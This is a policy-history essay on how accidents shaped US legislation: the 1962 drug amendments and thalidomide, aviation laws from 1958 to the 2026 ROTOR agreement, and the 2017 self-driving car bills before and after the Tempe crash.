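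Merrell had used the 1938 law's exemption for experimental drugs. The FDA thought the company had gone well beyond testing and asked the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department declined. As McFadyen read the department's letter, and as Rankin then recalled, the government's lawyers considered the FDA's rules on experimental drugs too vague to support a case.

### Three versions of the bill

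The news broke four days before the committee reported S. 1552 on July 19, so the pre-accident draft is strictly the text the committee had on July 14. But Eastland said members had spent many weeks going through the bill line by line and turned to thalidomide only after July 19, so the July 19 version is a reasonable baseline. It includes the results of the June bargaining. In 1973 Cohen could no longer list the 12 amendments, but he remembered that the main fights were over patents and the licensing of companies.

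| Subject | Kefauver's bill, April 1961 | Committee bill, July 1962 | Law, October 1962 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors' access to patented drugs | Compulsory licenses after three years | None | None | Dropped before the news |
| Patents on slight variants | Only if the government found a medical benefit | HEW could advise the Patent Office | HEW could advise the Patent Office | Weakened before the news |
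| Control of drug makers | A license | Registration, and inspection at least every two years | Registration, and inspection at least every two years | Weakened before the news |
| Proof that a new drug works | Required | Required | Required | Carried over |
| Reports of adverse effects | Still absent in April 1962 | Required | Required | Added before the news |

Thalidomide changed the bill. On August 4 Kennedy sent the committee seven amendments. The committee began discussing them on August 6 and voted unanimously on August 20 to recommend a set of changes. The version that Eastland then presented to the Senate let the government immediately suspend any drug that posed an imminent hazard to the public, a power Kennedy had not asked for in his April letter. It also replaced automatic approval with a 180-day deadline for the FDA to approve an application or offer the company a hearing.

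The final law tightened the rules for experimental drugs. Before testing a drug on people, a company had to show the FDA that the drug had been adequately tested in animals. Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) reported that this would include pregnant animals. Trial participants had to give informed consent.

Officials disagreed about how much the August changes mattered. McFadyen suggested that the 12 June amendments had "gutted" the bill and that Kennedy's seven helped tighten it, and Cohen agreed. But Cohen also said he had not thought the seven very important. HEW had worked on them before the thalidomide news, and he saw them as an "olive branch" that would let every side accept the result.

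Not every weakened clause made the law less useful. Some FDA officials liked Kefauver's proposal to license drug makers, but the agency's lawyer, William Goodrich, considered it unenforceable. He argued that officials with the power to take away a company's license rarely used it, because that would put the company out of business. Goodrich preferred to treat any drug made under poor conditions as adulterated, so the FDA could seize the product and prosecute the maker, and Congress adopted this approach. Cohen was especially proud of the rule. He said he had read the history of the 1938 Act and asked himself what its drafters could have added that would still have been useful decades later. He probably gave himself too much credit, since HEW's draft of July 1960 already had a version of the rule. All four provisions in that draft reached the final law in some form.

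The law gave the FDA control of prescription drug advertising and required labels and advertisements to show a drug's generic name in type at least half as large as the brand name. Ellenbogen thought the original idea of equal-sized type came from Kefauver. FDA officials had not seen the point of it. Rankin admitted that they thought Kefauver's economic provisions were "hog-wash", but said he later changed his mind because names did influence what doctors prescribed.

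The House approved the final text by 347 votes to 0 on October 4 (Voteview, *87th Congress > House > Vote 226*, 1962). Kennedy signed it six days later as the Drug Amendments of 1962. *Time* expected no drug prices to fall and thought some drugs might cost a few cents more.

### A safety failure and an effectiveness rule

A requirement to prove effectiveness would probably not have stopped thalidomide, which worked very well as a sedative and also relieved nausea. Merrell's application failed on safety. As the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* points out, the FDA kept the drug off the market using the 1938 law, which already required evidence of safety.

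The law's new animal tests would not reliably have caught thalidomide's dangers either. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. Closer control of experimental drugs was the most relevant remedy, because thalidomide had reached American women as an experimental drug. But Eastland told the Senate that the FDA could already set conditions on testing such drugs and had recently issued new regulations. The bill mostly made explicit the FDA's authority to demand records and reports.

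Rankin said that the thalidomide episode "didn't have to do with efficacy at all", but that it got the effectiveness rule into law. FDA officials had recommended the rule over the objections of some of the agency's doctors, who doubted that a government agency could judge whether a drug worked. Rankin said that nobody "had any idea it would pass".

Cohen, by contrast, said there was never any disagreement about effectiveness, and that even the drug companies did not make it a major issue. Rankin was probably thinking of the period when the FDA first took a position, and Cohen of the 1962 negotiations, when the industry was mostly concerned with patents and licensing. Both accounts agree that the rule was in the bill before the public had heard of thalidomide. The July bill did include it. Eastland said the committee's bill covered everything in Kennedy's April letter except controls on barbiturates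 and amphetamines, and the letter had endorsed the effectiveness provisions.

Whether a clause survived depended less on its connection to thalidomide than on how much opposition it still faced in July. The effectiveness rule had the administration's support, and the industry was not fighting it hard. Compulsory licensing had lost in committee, and the scandal gave Kefauver no new argument for it because the birth defects had nothing to do with prices.

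The accident helped everything that remained in the bill, which complicates Birkland's expectation that an accident helps the clauses that might have prevented it. Members of Congress wanted to vote for drug safety, and S. 1552 was the drug bill that was ready. In the terms used for comparing bills, it passed with additions, but it had lost its main aim before the accident.

McFadyen's introduction to the interviews concludes that there would probably have been no law without thalidomide, and *Time* wrote in 1962 that public shock had carried the bill, rather than Kefauver's three years of hearings. An account on the FDA's site says the scandal "unearthed" Kefauver's bill. That is an exaggeration, since the committee sent the bill to the Senate floor the same week. But no version had passed either chamber, and the House had barely begun work on it. Unanimous passage within three months is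 hard to explain without the accident.

The earlier work determined what Congress passed. Cohen remarked that without that work Congress could have approved a bill saying "We're against thalidomide." Rankin similarly thought that without Kefauver's investigation the FDA might have got a weaker bill sometime in the late 1960s. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns more generally that attention to one harmful drug can hide the longer institutional history behind a reform.

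The law also ordered the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962 worked. But the new advertising rules did not cover what drug company salespeople told doctors in person. In 1974 Rankin called this "a very broad gap" and did not know when anyone would close it.

### The dispute over the law's costs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the effectiveness rule in 1973. He used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, then projected how many drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. He estimated the amendments' effect as the difference between that projection and the actual number. Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2020), a post on a free-market economics blog, gives the result as a 60% drop in new drugs over the following decade.

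The rule was meant to keep out useless drugs, so having fewer drugs would be a loss only if some of the missing ones were useful. Peltzman argued that most of them were. He thought doctors had prescribed few ineffective drugs before 1962, so the law kept out few bad drugs and many good ones, and patients lost more than they gained.

Critics replied that the comparison could not separate the law from other changes at the time. The number of new drugs had already been falling for about three years when Kennedy signed the amendments. Thalidomide gave companies a reason to test more carefully, whatever the law required, and scientists may simply have used up the easier discoveries. Counting new drugs also gives a copy of an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough.

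In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to avoid the first problem by comparing the United States with Britain, which had no similar law in the 1960s. The productivity of drug research fell in both countries, but more steeply in the United States. That suggests the amendments explain part of the fall and that Peltzman's method attributed too much of it to them. The comparison does not settle whether the drugs that never appeared would have been worth having.

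The cost of trials also affected which diseases companies worked on. The 1962 law required rigorous but expensive testing, and *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, which few companies want to develop because too few patients need them, to the period after it passed. Supporters of the law can point out that it proved workable. Many doctors had believed that only the physician at the bedside could judge whether a drug helped, but Rankin thought experience had proved them wrong.

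*Path dependency* goes further than Peltzman and calls the amendments "crisis-driven regulatory panic". The dates do not support this description of the effectiveness rule. Larrick raised the idea before Kefauver's subcommittee in June 1960, and S. 1552 contained the rule from April 1961, 15 months before the *Post*'s story. Senators held hearings on the bill from July 1961 to February 1962. The description fits the August amendments better, because the committee settled them in about two weeks.

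## US aviation laws of 1958, 2018 and 2024

Both drug laws began as bills that were already before Congress when the deaths became public. The accidents associated with the aviation laws came at other stages. In 1958, two midair collisions occurred after the government had agreed on a reform plan but before it had introduced a bill. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed 24 days after President Donald Trump signed a law that gave aircraft manufacturers more control over safety approvals. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, eight months after Congress had allowed more flights there. The dates do not support blaming the last two laws for the accidents that followed them.

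### The Grand Canyon collision and the 1957 Act

On June 30, 1956, a Trans World Airlines Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both crews were flying under visual flight rules, which left pilots to see and avoid each other, rather than instrument flight rules, under which controllers kept aircraft apart. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, did not yet exist. According to the FAA's historical chronology (2022), 65 midair collisions had occurred in the United States between 1950 and 1955, and air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War.

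Several bodies shared control of US airspace. The Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, part of the Commerce Department, enforced them and ran civilian air traffic control. The armed forces operated their own systems. A committee of these agencies was supposed to settle airspace disputes, but it could act only if every member agreed. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* quotes Elwood "Pete" Quesada, a retired general who later ran the FAA, calling it an "abortive conglomerate of conflicting interest".

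Work on reform had begun before the collision. A group of outside experts told the White House in December 1955 that the country needed a long-range plan for aviation facilities. In February 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to write one. A House subcommittee opened hearings on the federal role in aviation on June 25, five days before the accident.

The collision made the work more urgent. Curtis issued an interim report in April 1957 so that Congress could act on it that year. It proposed a temporary Airways Modernization Board to develop one air traffic control system for civilian and military aircraft. The Cabinet approved the idea within two days. Eisenhower signed the Airways Modernization Act on August 14. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, its text was almost word for word the draft that Curtis had recommended.

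The Board developed and chose equipment but did not direct traffic. It mattered for later legislation mainly because of two clauses. One was a *sunset clause*, which would close the Board on June 30, 1960, unless Congress renewed it. The other was a nonbinding statement that Congress should receive a plan for an independent aviation authority, following Curtis's conclusions, by January 15, 1959. Congress had therefore endorsed the outline of a permanent agency eight months before the next major accident.

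The Civil Aeronautics Administration's budget for airway facilities also rose, from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $75 million in fiscal 1957. The collision probably does not explain all of this increase, since fiscal 1957 started the day after it.

### Two collisions in spring 1958

Curtis's final report, in May 1957, recommended an independent Federal Aviation Agency to manage the airspace for both civilian and military aircraft. Eisenhower put Quesada in charge of carrying out the plan. They hoped to have a bill ready for Congress in January 1959.

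*Federal Aviation Act (1958)*, an encyclopedia article, describes a split between legislators who saw the Airways Modernization Board as a stopgap and those who wanted to give it time to work. The interim law had formally committed Congress to permanent reform, but it had also given some legislators a reason to wait.

On April 21, 1958, an Air Force fighter collided with a United Air Lines DC-7 near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On May 20 a military training jet hit a Capital Airlines Viscount over Brunswick, Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma, who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee, introduced S. 3880 the next day. The chair of the House Commerce Committee introduced the same bill there. By May 22 Monroney had 33 cosponsors.

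A law creating a federal agency cannot be drafted overnight, so much of the text must have existed before the Maryland collision, though the dates do not show that it existed before the one near Las Vegas a month earlier. The design was older than both accidents. Time's *The Bird Watcher* named Monroney as the senator who had most clearly taken up Curtis's report while it circulated among dozens of committees and agencies.

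In his *Special Message to the Congress* of June 13, 1958, Eisenhower wrote that he had intended to propose the Federal Aviation Agency early in the next session, but that the Maryland collision had shown the need to be "so urgent that the consolidation should be undertaken now." By this account, the accident brought the proposal forward by about seven months. The message does not show how long Congress would have spent on a bill introduced in January 1959 without a recent fatal accident.

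To catch up with Congress, the administration asked the Senate to let it testify two weeks later than planned. On June 3 Eisenhower and Quesada met the Commerce Secretary and the Deputy Defense Secretary to make sure both departments would give up some of their powers. Quesada then went through the Senate bill line by line and proposed a long list of amendments, most of which the committee accepted. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on July 14, and the House passed its version the same way on August 4. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23, 95 days after the Maryland collision.

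### How much of the 1958 Act was planned

Since no bill was pending before the spring collisions, the best baseline is Curtis's plan and the laws then in force.

| Subject | Before April 1958 | Act of August 1958 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency to manage civilian and military air traffic | Curtis's plan, endorsed by Congress in 1957 | Created | Carried over |
| Airways Modernization Board | Temporary, until June 1960 | Absorbed into the new agency | Carried over |
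| Writing safety rules | Curtis would move this from the Civil Aeronautics Board to the agency | Moved | Carried over |
| Investigating accidents | Curtis would move this too | Stayed with the Board, with the agency able to take part | Dropped |
| Airline routes and fares | 1938 law | 1938 rules, almost unchanged | Carried over from the old law |

In *The Federal Aviation Act of 1958* (1959), John Gelder, then an editor of the *Michigan Law Review*, examined how Congress changed the bill over the summer. The hardest bargaining was over how much power the agency's head, the Administrator, should have and how far it should extend to military flying. The original draft let the Administrator veto the location of new military airfields and missile sites. The final Act gave the president the final decision, although the Senate committee strongly disapproved of this change.

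Section 307(f) of the *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* also let the armed forces depart from air traffic rules in a "military emergency or urgent military necessity", an exception Eisenhower had asked for. Military authorities had to notify the Administrator first, but they decided for themselves when a necessity existed. Gelder called this an "escape hatch" and warned that arbitrary use could hamper the Administrator.

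In three months of quick work after the accidents, Congress made concessions but also strengthened the bill in at least one other place. An early draft would have let anyone facing economic hardship appeal a safety regulation to the Civil Aeronautics Board. Congress removed the clause because, in practice, it would have made every regulation open to appeal.

Gelder writes that the drafters of the 1958 Act had no time for a complete revision, so they copied the 1938 rules on airline routes and fares into it. The House and Senate negotiators stated that this did not mean they endorsed how agencies and courts had interpreted those rules. The rules lasted until Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978.

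The Civil Aeronautics Board took the most immediate safety measure under its existing powers, without needing the Act. On May 28, eight days after the Maryland collision, it authorized routes on which all aircraft had to fly under a controller's direction, whatever the weather. Five such routes opened on a trial basis on June 15. The armed forces had already agreed to cut back some of their flying. The Act added a single official in charge of the rules for both civilian and military aircraft.

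The 1957 Act could hardly have prevented the spring 1958 collisions, because its Board had existed for only eight months when the first one happened. Eisenhower told Congress that the new systems would take some time to make a difference. A law creating the permanent agency in 1957 might have done more, but that agency would also have been only months old.

### Delegated certification

The 1958 Act also contained a short section that became important in the 737 MAX case. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must certify that the design meets its safety standards. This involves thousands of separate findings, for example that a part will withstand a certain load or that pilots can cope with a certain failure. Section 314 let the Administrator delegate the necessary examination, inspection and testing, and even the issuing of certificates, to "any properly qualified private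 person". The Administrator could withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason, and could reconsider any decision a private person had made.

In practice, many of these people worked for the manufacturers. An engineer employed by Boeing could check part of a Boeing design on the FAA's behalf. This arrangement, known as *delegated certification*, creates an obvious conflict of interest, but manufacturers have far more engineers than the FAA and know their own designs better. Delegation also lets the FAA's staff concentrate on whatever is new or most dangerous.

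For decades the FAA appointed these representatives one by one. In 2005 it adopted a rule that let it delegate to a whole company instead, under an *organization designation authorization* (ODA). The company runs a unit and selects its members, who make findings for the FAA by following a procedures manual that the FAA has approved. Boeing has held an ODA since 2009.

The FAA made this change by regulation, using powers that Congress had granted long before. Manufacturers were therefore already doing much of the certification work when Congress took up the subject, which matters for judging the 2018 Act.

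### The 2018 Act

Congress renews the FAA's funding and powers every few years in a large reauthorization bill. Since a lapse would disrupt air travel, provisions that might not pass alone have a better chance in this bill. Trump signed the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 on October 5, 2018. It covered subjects from airport grants to drones, and its second title dealt with certification.

Section 212 changed how the FAA dealt with companies that held an ODA:

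- The FAA had to "delegate fully" every function listed in a company's approved manual. It could limit a function only if an inspection or investigation after the delegation showed that safety and the public interest required it.
- A new ODA office had to remove low-risk and medium-risk restrictions from existing manuals when a company asked, unless the company's poor performance justified keeping them.
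- The FAA had to keep inspecting how companies carried out their delegated work.

Other sections of the 2018 Act required the FAA to set performance goals that included making full use of delegation, created a process with deadlines for settling certification disputes, and ordered an expert review of the ODA system. The 1958 Act had already allowed the Administrator to delegate work and take it back for any reason. The 2018 Act left the FAA with authority over delegation, but required it to delegate the listed functions and to have evidence before restricting them.

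This was a loosening provision in a much larger law. The Senate had passed closely similar sections in 2016, in an aviation bill that never became law, so the provision was not a last-minute addition. In *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019), Natalie Kitroeff and David Gelles of the *New York Times* found that Boeing and its allies had helped shape the language. The FAA had warned during the drafting that the proposal would "not be in the best interest of safety".

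### The 737 MAX crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAX 8s.

The MAX was an updated version of an older airliner, with larger engines mounted farther forward. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents a faulty reading activated the software repeatedly, and the crews lost control. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and react within seconds. It had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

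The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, 19 months before the 2018 Act, so the Act cannot have caused the design or its approval. But the older system of delegation played a part. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, was harsher. It blamed faulty assumptions and concealment at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

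A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA should keep it. This conclusion can be reconciled with the view that delegation was at fault. Delegation can work well for routine findings but still fail when a company does not tell the regulator how much a system has changed, as happened when Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the design.

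The first crash had little political effect. The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and Congress held its first hearings on it, only after the second crash. So Congress would probably have kept the delegation clause even if the Lion Air accident had happened a month earlier, while the bill was pending. The crash occurred abroad, its cause was unclear at first, and early attention went to the airline's maintenance and the crew.

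### What the 2020 Act reversed, kept and added

Congress responded to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The House passed a version by voice vote on November 17, 2020, and the final text became law on December 27 as part of a year-end spending package, 21 months after the second crash. By then Congress had the results of several investigations.

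| Subject | Position after the 2018 Act | December 2020 Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to manufacturers | Allowed and encouraged | Allowed, with closer supervision | Kept |
| Critical features of an airliner | Part of the general duty to delegate | No delegation until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how people will react, except for routine tasks | Cut back |
| Choice of company staff who act for the FAA | Left to the company | FAA must approve each new member, starting in 2022 | Reversed the FAA's earlier practice |
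| Systems that act without the pilots' command | No specific duty in the statute | Manufacturer must disclose them to the FAA | Added |
| Managers who interfere with staff acting for the FAA | No specific penalty in the statute | Civil penalties | Added |

The 2020 Act also gave manufacturing employees whistleblower protection and stopped the FAA from rewarding its staff for meeting certification schedules. It set up another expert panel to examine companies such as Boeing that held ODAs for large airliners. The panel reported in February 2024 that there was still a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

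The 2020 Act restricted full delegation where a mistake could be catastrophic, but it did not simply repeal what Congress had done in 2018. Its rule on approving individual staff members reversed a change made by the FAA's 2005 regulation, and its disclosure rule addressed a problem specific to MCAS. Congress kept the basic system of delegating work to manufacturers' staff because the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to replace them.

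The 2018 provision stood in its original form for only 26 months, whereas US law went 24 years without requiring proof that new drugs worked. One reason for the difference is that the crashes exposed flaws in the system the provision had loosened, although the provision did not cause the crashes. The gap in drug law let ineffective medicines onto the market without causing a visible disaster.

Congress later weakened some of its 2020 reforms. One section barred the FAA from certifying, after two years, any new airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing's MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still uncertified when the deadline arrived in December 2022, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the MAX fleet. A clause written after an accident can also lose support once the industry shows what it will cost.

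### The 2024 Act and Reagan National Airport

The next long reauthorization became law on May 16, 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee described it as a five-year bill to strengthen aviation safety, consumer protection and the aviation workforce. It also allowed five more round trips a day at Reagan National Airport, across the Potomac River from Washington. Federal rules limit the number of flights there and generally bar nonstop flights of more than 1,250 miles, but the Act let the new flights exceed that distance. Senators from Virginia and Maryland opposed the change, arguing that the airport was already too crowded and citing a recent near-collision on its runways.

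On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet arriving from Wichita, Kansas, collided over the Potomac with an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The added flights did not cause the collision, because airlines did not begin them until March 2025. The Wichita route had opened in January 2024, four months before the Act, and was within the distance limit. Helicopters and airliners had been coming too close for years. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reported in March 2025 that an airliner and a helicopter had been less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically 15,214 times near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024.

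The 2024 Act, like every earlier law, failed to prevent the accident, but it did not create the conditions for it. A fairer criticism is that Congress spent months writing a safety law without addressing the danger that led to the accident. The investigation found that the FAA had missed years of warning signs, according to *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

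### The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act

The main remedy Congress then considered involved ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft uses satellite navigation to work out its position. ADS-B Out broadcasts that position to controllers and other aircraft. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and lets pilots see the traffic around them. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in busy airspace since 2020 but has not required ADS-B In, which the NTSB first recommended in 2008.

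The Black Hawk was flying with ADS-B Out switched off, under an exception for sensitive government missions. Investigators found that the equipment would not have worked anyway. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, has said that the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In. ADS-B In can show aircraft that are not transmitting because ground stations can also relay the positions of aircraft that controllers see on radar.

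Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, introduced the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act on July 29, 2025, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, became its lead cosponsor. The bill would have required ADS-B In and tightened the military's exceptions to ADS-B Out. The Senate passed it unanimously on December 17, before the NTSB had finished its investigation. The board completed its review in late January 2026 and made about 50 safety recommendations. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the board found that neither aircraft had adequate equipment to alert its crew to the other.

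The White House, the Defense Department and the NTSB supported the bill at that point. But it had stalled in the House over the cost of the equipment and proposed exemptions for private flying, according to AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act*. On February 20 House members introduced a rival bill, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act. The Defense Department then withdrew its support for the Senate bill, according to Duquesne University School of Law's *U.S. House Rejects ROTOR Act after Pentagon Withdraws Support*.

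The House voted on the ROTOR Act on February 24 under suspension of the rules, a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill failed 264 to 133, according to The Lobby News' *ROTOR Act*. If one member had switched from no to yes, it would have gone to the president.

The ALERT Act was broader and tried to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations. The sections listed in the *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* include upgrades to collision-avoidance systems, equipment for helicopters and limits on some uses of ADS-B data. The bill also required ADS-B In but let private pilots use portable receivers. AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026) reports that the House passed it on April 14 by 396 votes to 10. Each chamber had now passed its own bill, and neither would accept the other's unchanged.

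Negotiations lasted from the spring until December. The leaders of the two transportation committees settled the civilian provisions on November 17, but the rules for military aircraft, which involved both chambers' Armed Services committees, remained open (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The airline pilots' union wanted ADS-B In built into the cockpit, with visual and audible alerts, instead of on portable devices.

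On December 7 all four committees announced a final agreement under the ROTOR name. It contains parts of both bills:

- Aircraft that must broadcast their position, including military ones, would need ADS-B In by the end of 2031. Larger aircraft would need a built-in system with audible and visual alerts, while some others could use portable devices.
- The exception for sensitive government missions would no longer cover routine flights, flights to maintain pilots' skills or flights carrying most federal officials. The FAA would have a year to rewrite its rules.
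- The FAA would review helicopter routes near airports and gain an office for coordination with the Defense Department.

The first two items come from Daleo's *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (2026) and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The military exception resembles the one Gelder criticized in 1959, although it comes from a later FAA rule and not from the 1958 Act. Both exceptions were weak because they were loosely defined and depended on the military's restraint. The new text addresses this by listing flights that do not qualify and adding a yearly review of the exceptions and audits of how well the FAA enforces them.

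The bargaining weakened the first draft in some ways, since the deadline is nearly seven years after the collision and some pilots may use cheaper equipment. But the agreement covers more of the accident's causes than a requirement for cockpit equipment alone would have. The ROTOR Act's narrow failure in February gave the House time to push for those additions, though it also meant more than nine months without any law.

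Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, 95 days after the Maryland collision but almost 26 months after the one over the Grand Canyon. The 2026 agreement came 22 months after the Washington collision, so the contrast with 1958 is smaller than it first looks. The last stage was so fast in 1958 because a plan already existed and Eisenhower got the Commerce and Defense departments to agree before the Senate committee wrote its final text. In 2026 the Defense Department objected after one chamber had already passed its bill.

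On December 7, 2026, the agreement was not yet law. Committee leaders expected to put it into a year-end package, most likely a government funding bill that Congress planned to vote on that week. If Congress does not pass the agreement in some form before noon on January 3, 2027, both the ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act will die. The NTSB had closed only three of its 50 recommendations from the accident.

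## The US self-driving car bills and the 2018 death in Tempe

The drug laws began as bills to tighten regulation, and deaths helped them pass, but the self-driving car bills of 2017 were mainly meant to loosen regulation. They would have allowed many more cars that did not meet federal safety standards and stopped states from setting certain rules. On March 18, 2018, while the Senate's version was waiting for a floor vote, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. No version became law. The five senators best known for blocking the bill had all objected to it before Herzberg died, so the accident may not explain why it failed.

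### The two bills of 2017

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for new vehicles in the United States. Each manufacturer certifies that its own cars comply, without needing NHTSA's approval before selling them, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a defect. Many of the standards assume a human driver, for example by specifying where the steering wheel and mirrors go. A company that wanted to sell a car without such features needed an exemption, which in most cases covered no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

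Engineers grade driving automation in levels. In a Level 2 car the software steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the software does all the driving in some conditions but can ask a person to take over. At Levels 4 and 5 it needs no human backup. The bills covered Levels 3 to 5.

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act on September 6, 2017, by voice vote under suspension of the rules (Congressional Record, 2017). The Senate Commerce Committee approved the AV START Act without opposition on October 4. It had accepted 26 amendments, according to its *Summary of Safety Improvements & Additional Edits* (2018). One lowered the bill's caps on exempt vehicles, and another ended the larger exemptions after ten years.

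| Subject | SELF DRIVE Act, passed by the House | AV START Act, as the Senate committee reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cap on exempt cars | 25,000, rising to 100,000 | 15,000, rising to 80,000 |
| State rules on design, construction and performance | Barred | Barred in nine subjects until a federal standard covers the subject |
| Safety documents | Safety certifications, under a rule due in 24 months | A safety evaluation report, starting 90 days after enactment |

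A federal rule that cancels or forbids state laws on the same subject is called *preemption*, and it later divided Congress over AI bills too. NHTSA's standards already preempted differing state standards on the same aspect of a car's performance. AV START would have gone further by barring state rules on subjects where NHTSA had no standard, until NHTSA wrote one.

AV START required a manufacturer to describe in a safety evaluation report how it had assessed and tested each of the nine subjects on which states could not act, among them cybersecurity, crash protection and the conditions the car could handle. Eno Center for Transportation's *Comparative Print of Text of S. 1885, AV START Act* (2018), which merges the committee's bill with a later draft, shows that the Transportation Secretary had to review the report and could ask for more information, but could not make testing or sale conditional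 on the review.

Neither bill set a minimum level of performance for driving software or made a company pass a government test before using it on public roads. The House bill required crash information only for exempted vehicles. Neither bill had rules for the people behind the wheel of test cars.

Supporters thought such rules were premature and that delay would lead to more deaths, since about 40,000 people a year were dying on US roads. They also worried that companies would face conflicting state laws. In Reason's *The Senate's Driverless Car Bill Is Broadly Deregulatory and Promisingly Bipartisan*, the transportation analyst Baruch Feigenbaum asks, "If you had 50 different requirements, what would carmakers do?"

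### Objections before the crash

The National Governors Association and other state groups objected to the bill in two letters to the House, sent on July 26 and September 5, 2017, but the House still passed it, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption* (2017).

Passing a bill was harder in the Senate. In November 2017 the Commerce Committee's chair, John Thune of South Dakota, asked every Senate office whether it objected to passing AV START by unanimous consent. One Republican and several Democrats placed holds, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* (2017). The Republican, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, was worried about state laws that protect car dealers, and he seems to have withdrawn his hold after the sponsors addressed this. Dianne Feinstein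 of California was "strongly opposed" to the bill and did not want untested cars on freeways. The Senate also had little time, because it had to pass a tax bill, government funding and disaster relief before the holidays.

On February 12, 2018, five weeks before the crash, McKinnon (2018) reported in *Self-Driving Car Safety Legislation Stalls in The Senate* that three Democrats had holds on the bill: Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Edward Markey of Massachusetts. Blumenthal wanted more protection for passengers and pedestrians, while Markey was more concerned with hacking and privacy. Thune said the bill would become law even if that took a debate on the Senate floor.

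Consumer groups wrote to the committee on March 2 about forced arbitration, in which a contract sends future disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They feared that people injured by a self-driving car would lose the right to sue.

On March 14, four days before Herzberg was killed, Feinstein, Blumenthal, Markey, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and Tom Udall of New Mexico set out their terms in a letter to the bill's sponsors (Office of Sen. Tom Udall, 2018). They accepted that self-driving cars could save many lives and that the country needed an interim framework. But they wanted the preemption of state rules to have an end date, because otherwise it could last forever without any federal standard. They also asked for caps for each company instead of each model, clear protection for state traffic laws, and safety reports for Level 2 cars.

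### From the crash to the December draft

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night when the Uber car, a modified Volvo with an operator at the wheel, hit her. Within ten days Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's permission to test in the state.

The day after the crash, a group of safety and consumer organizations asked the committee to delay AV START until the NTSB had finished investigating the Uber crash and an earlier Tesla crash (Consumer Federation of America, 2018). Most of their letter was a detailed list of changes, from a "vision test" for driving software to a duty to report every crash. The organizations had probably prepared much of that list before the crash, and the request to wait was the part that depended on Herzberg's death.

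Thune used the death to argue for the bill. The *Los Angeles Times* quoted him in December 2018 as saying that Congress needed to update the rules, make manufacturers address safety and give regulators more expertise. The FDA had used the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths similarly, but Thune had a harder case to make because the FDA's bill banned dangerous drugs, whereas AV START's best-known provisions relaxed requirements on the industry.

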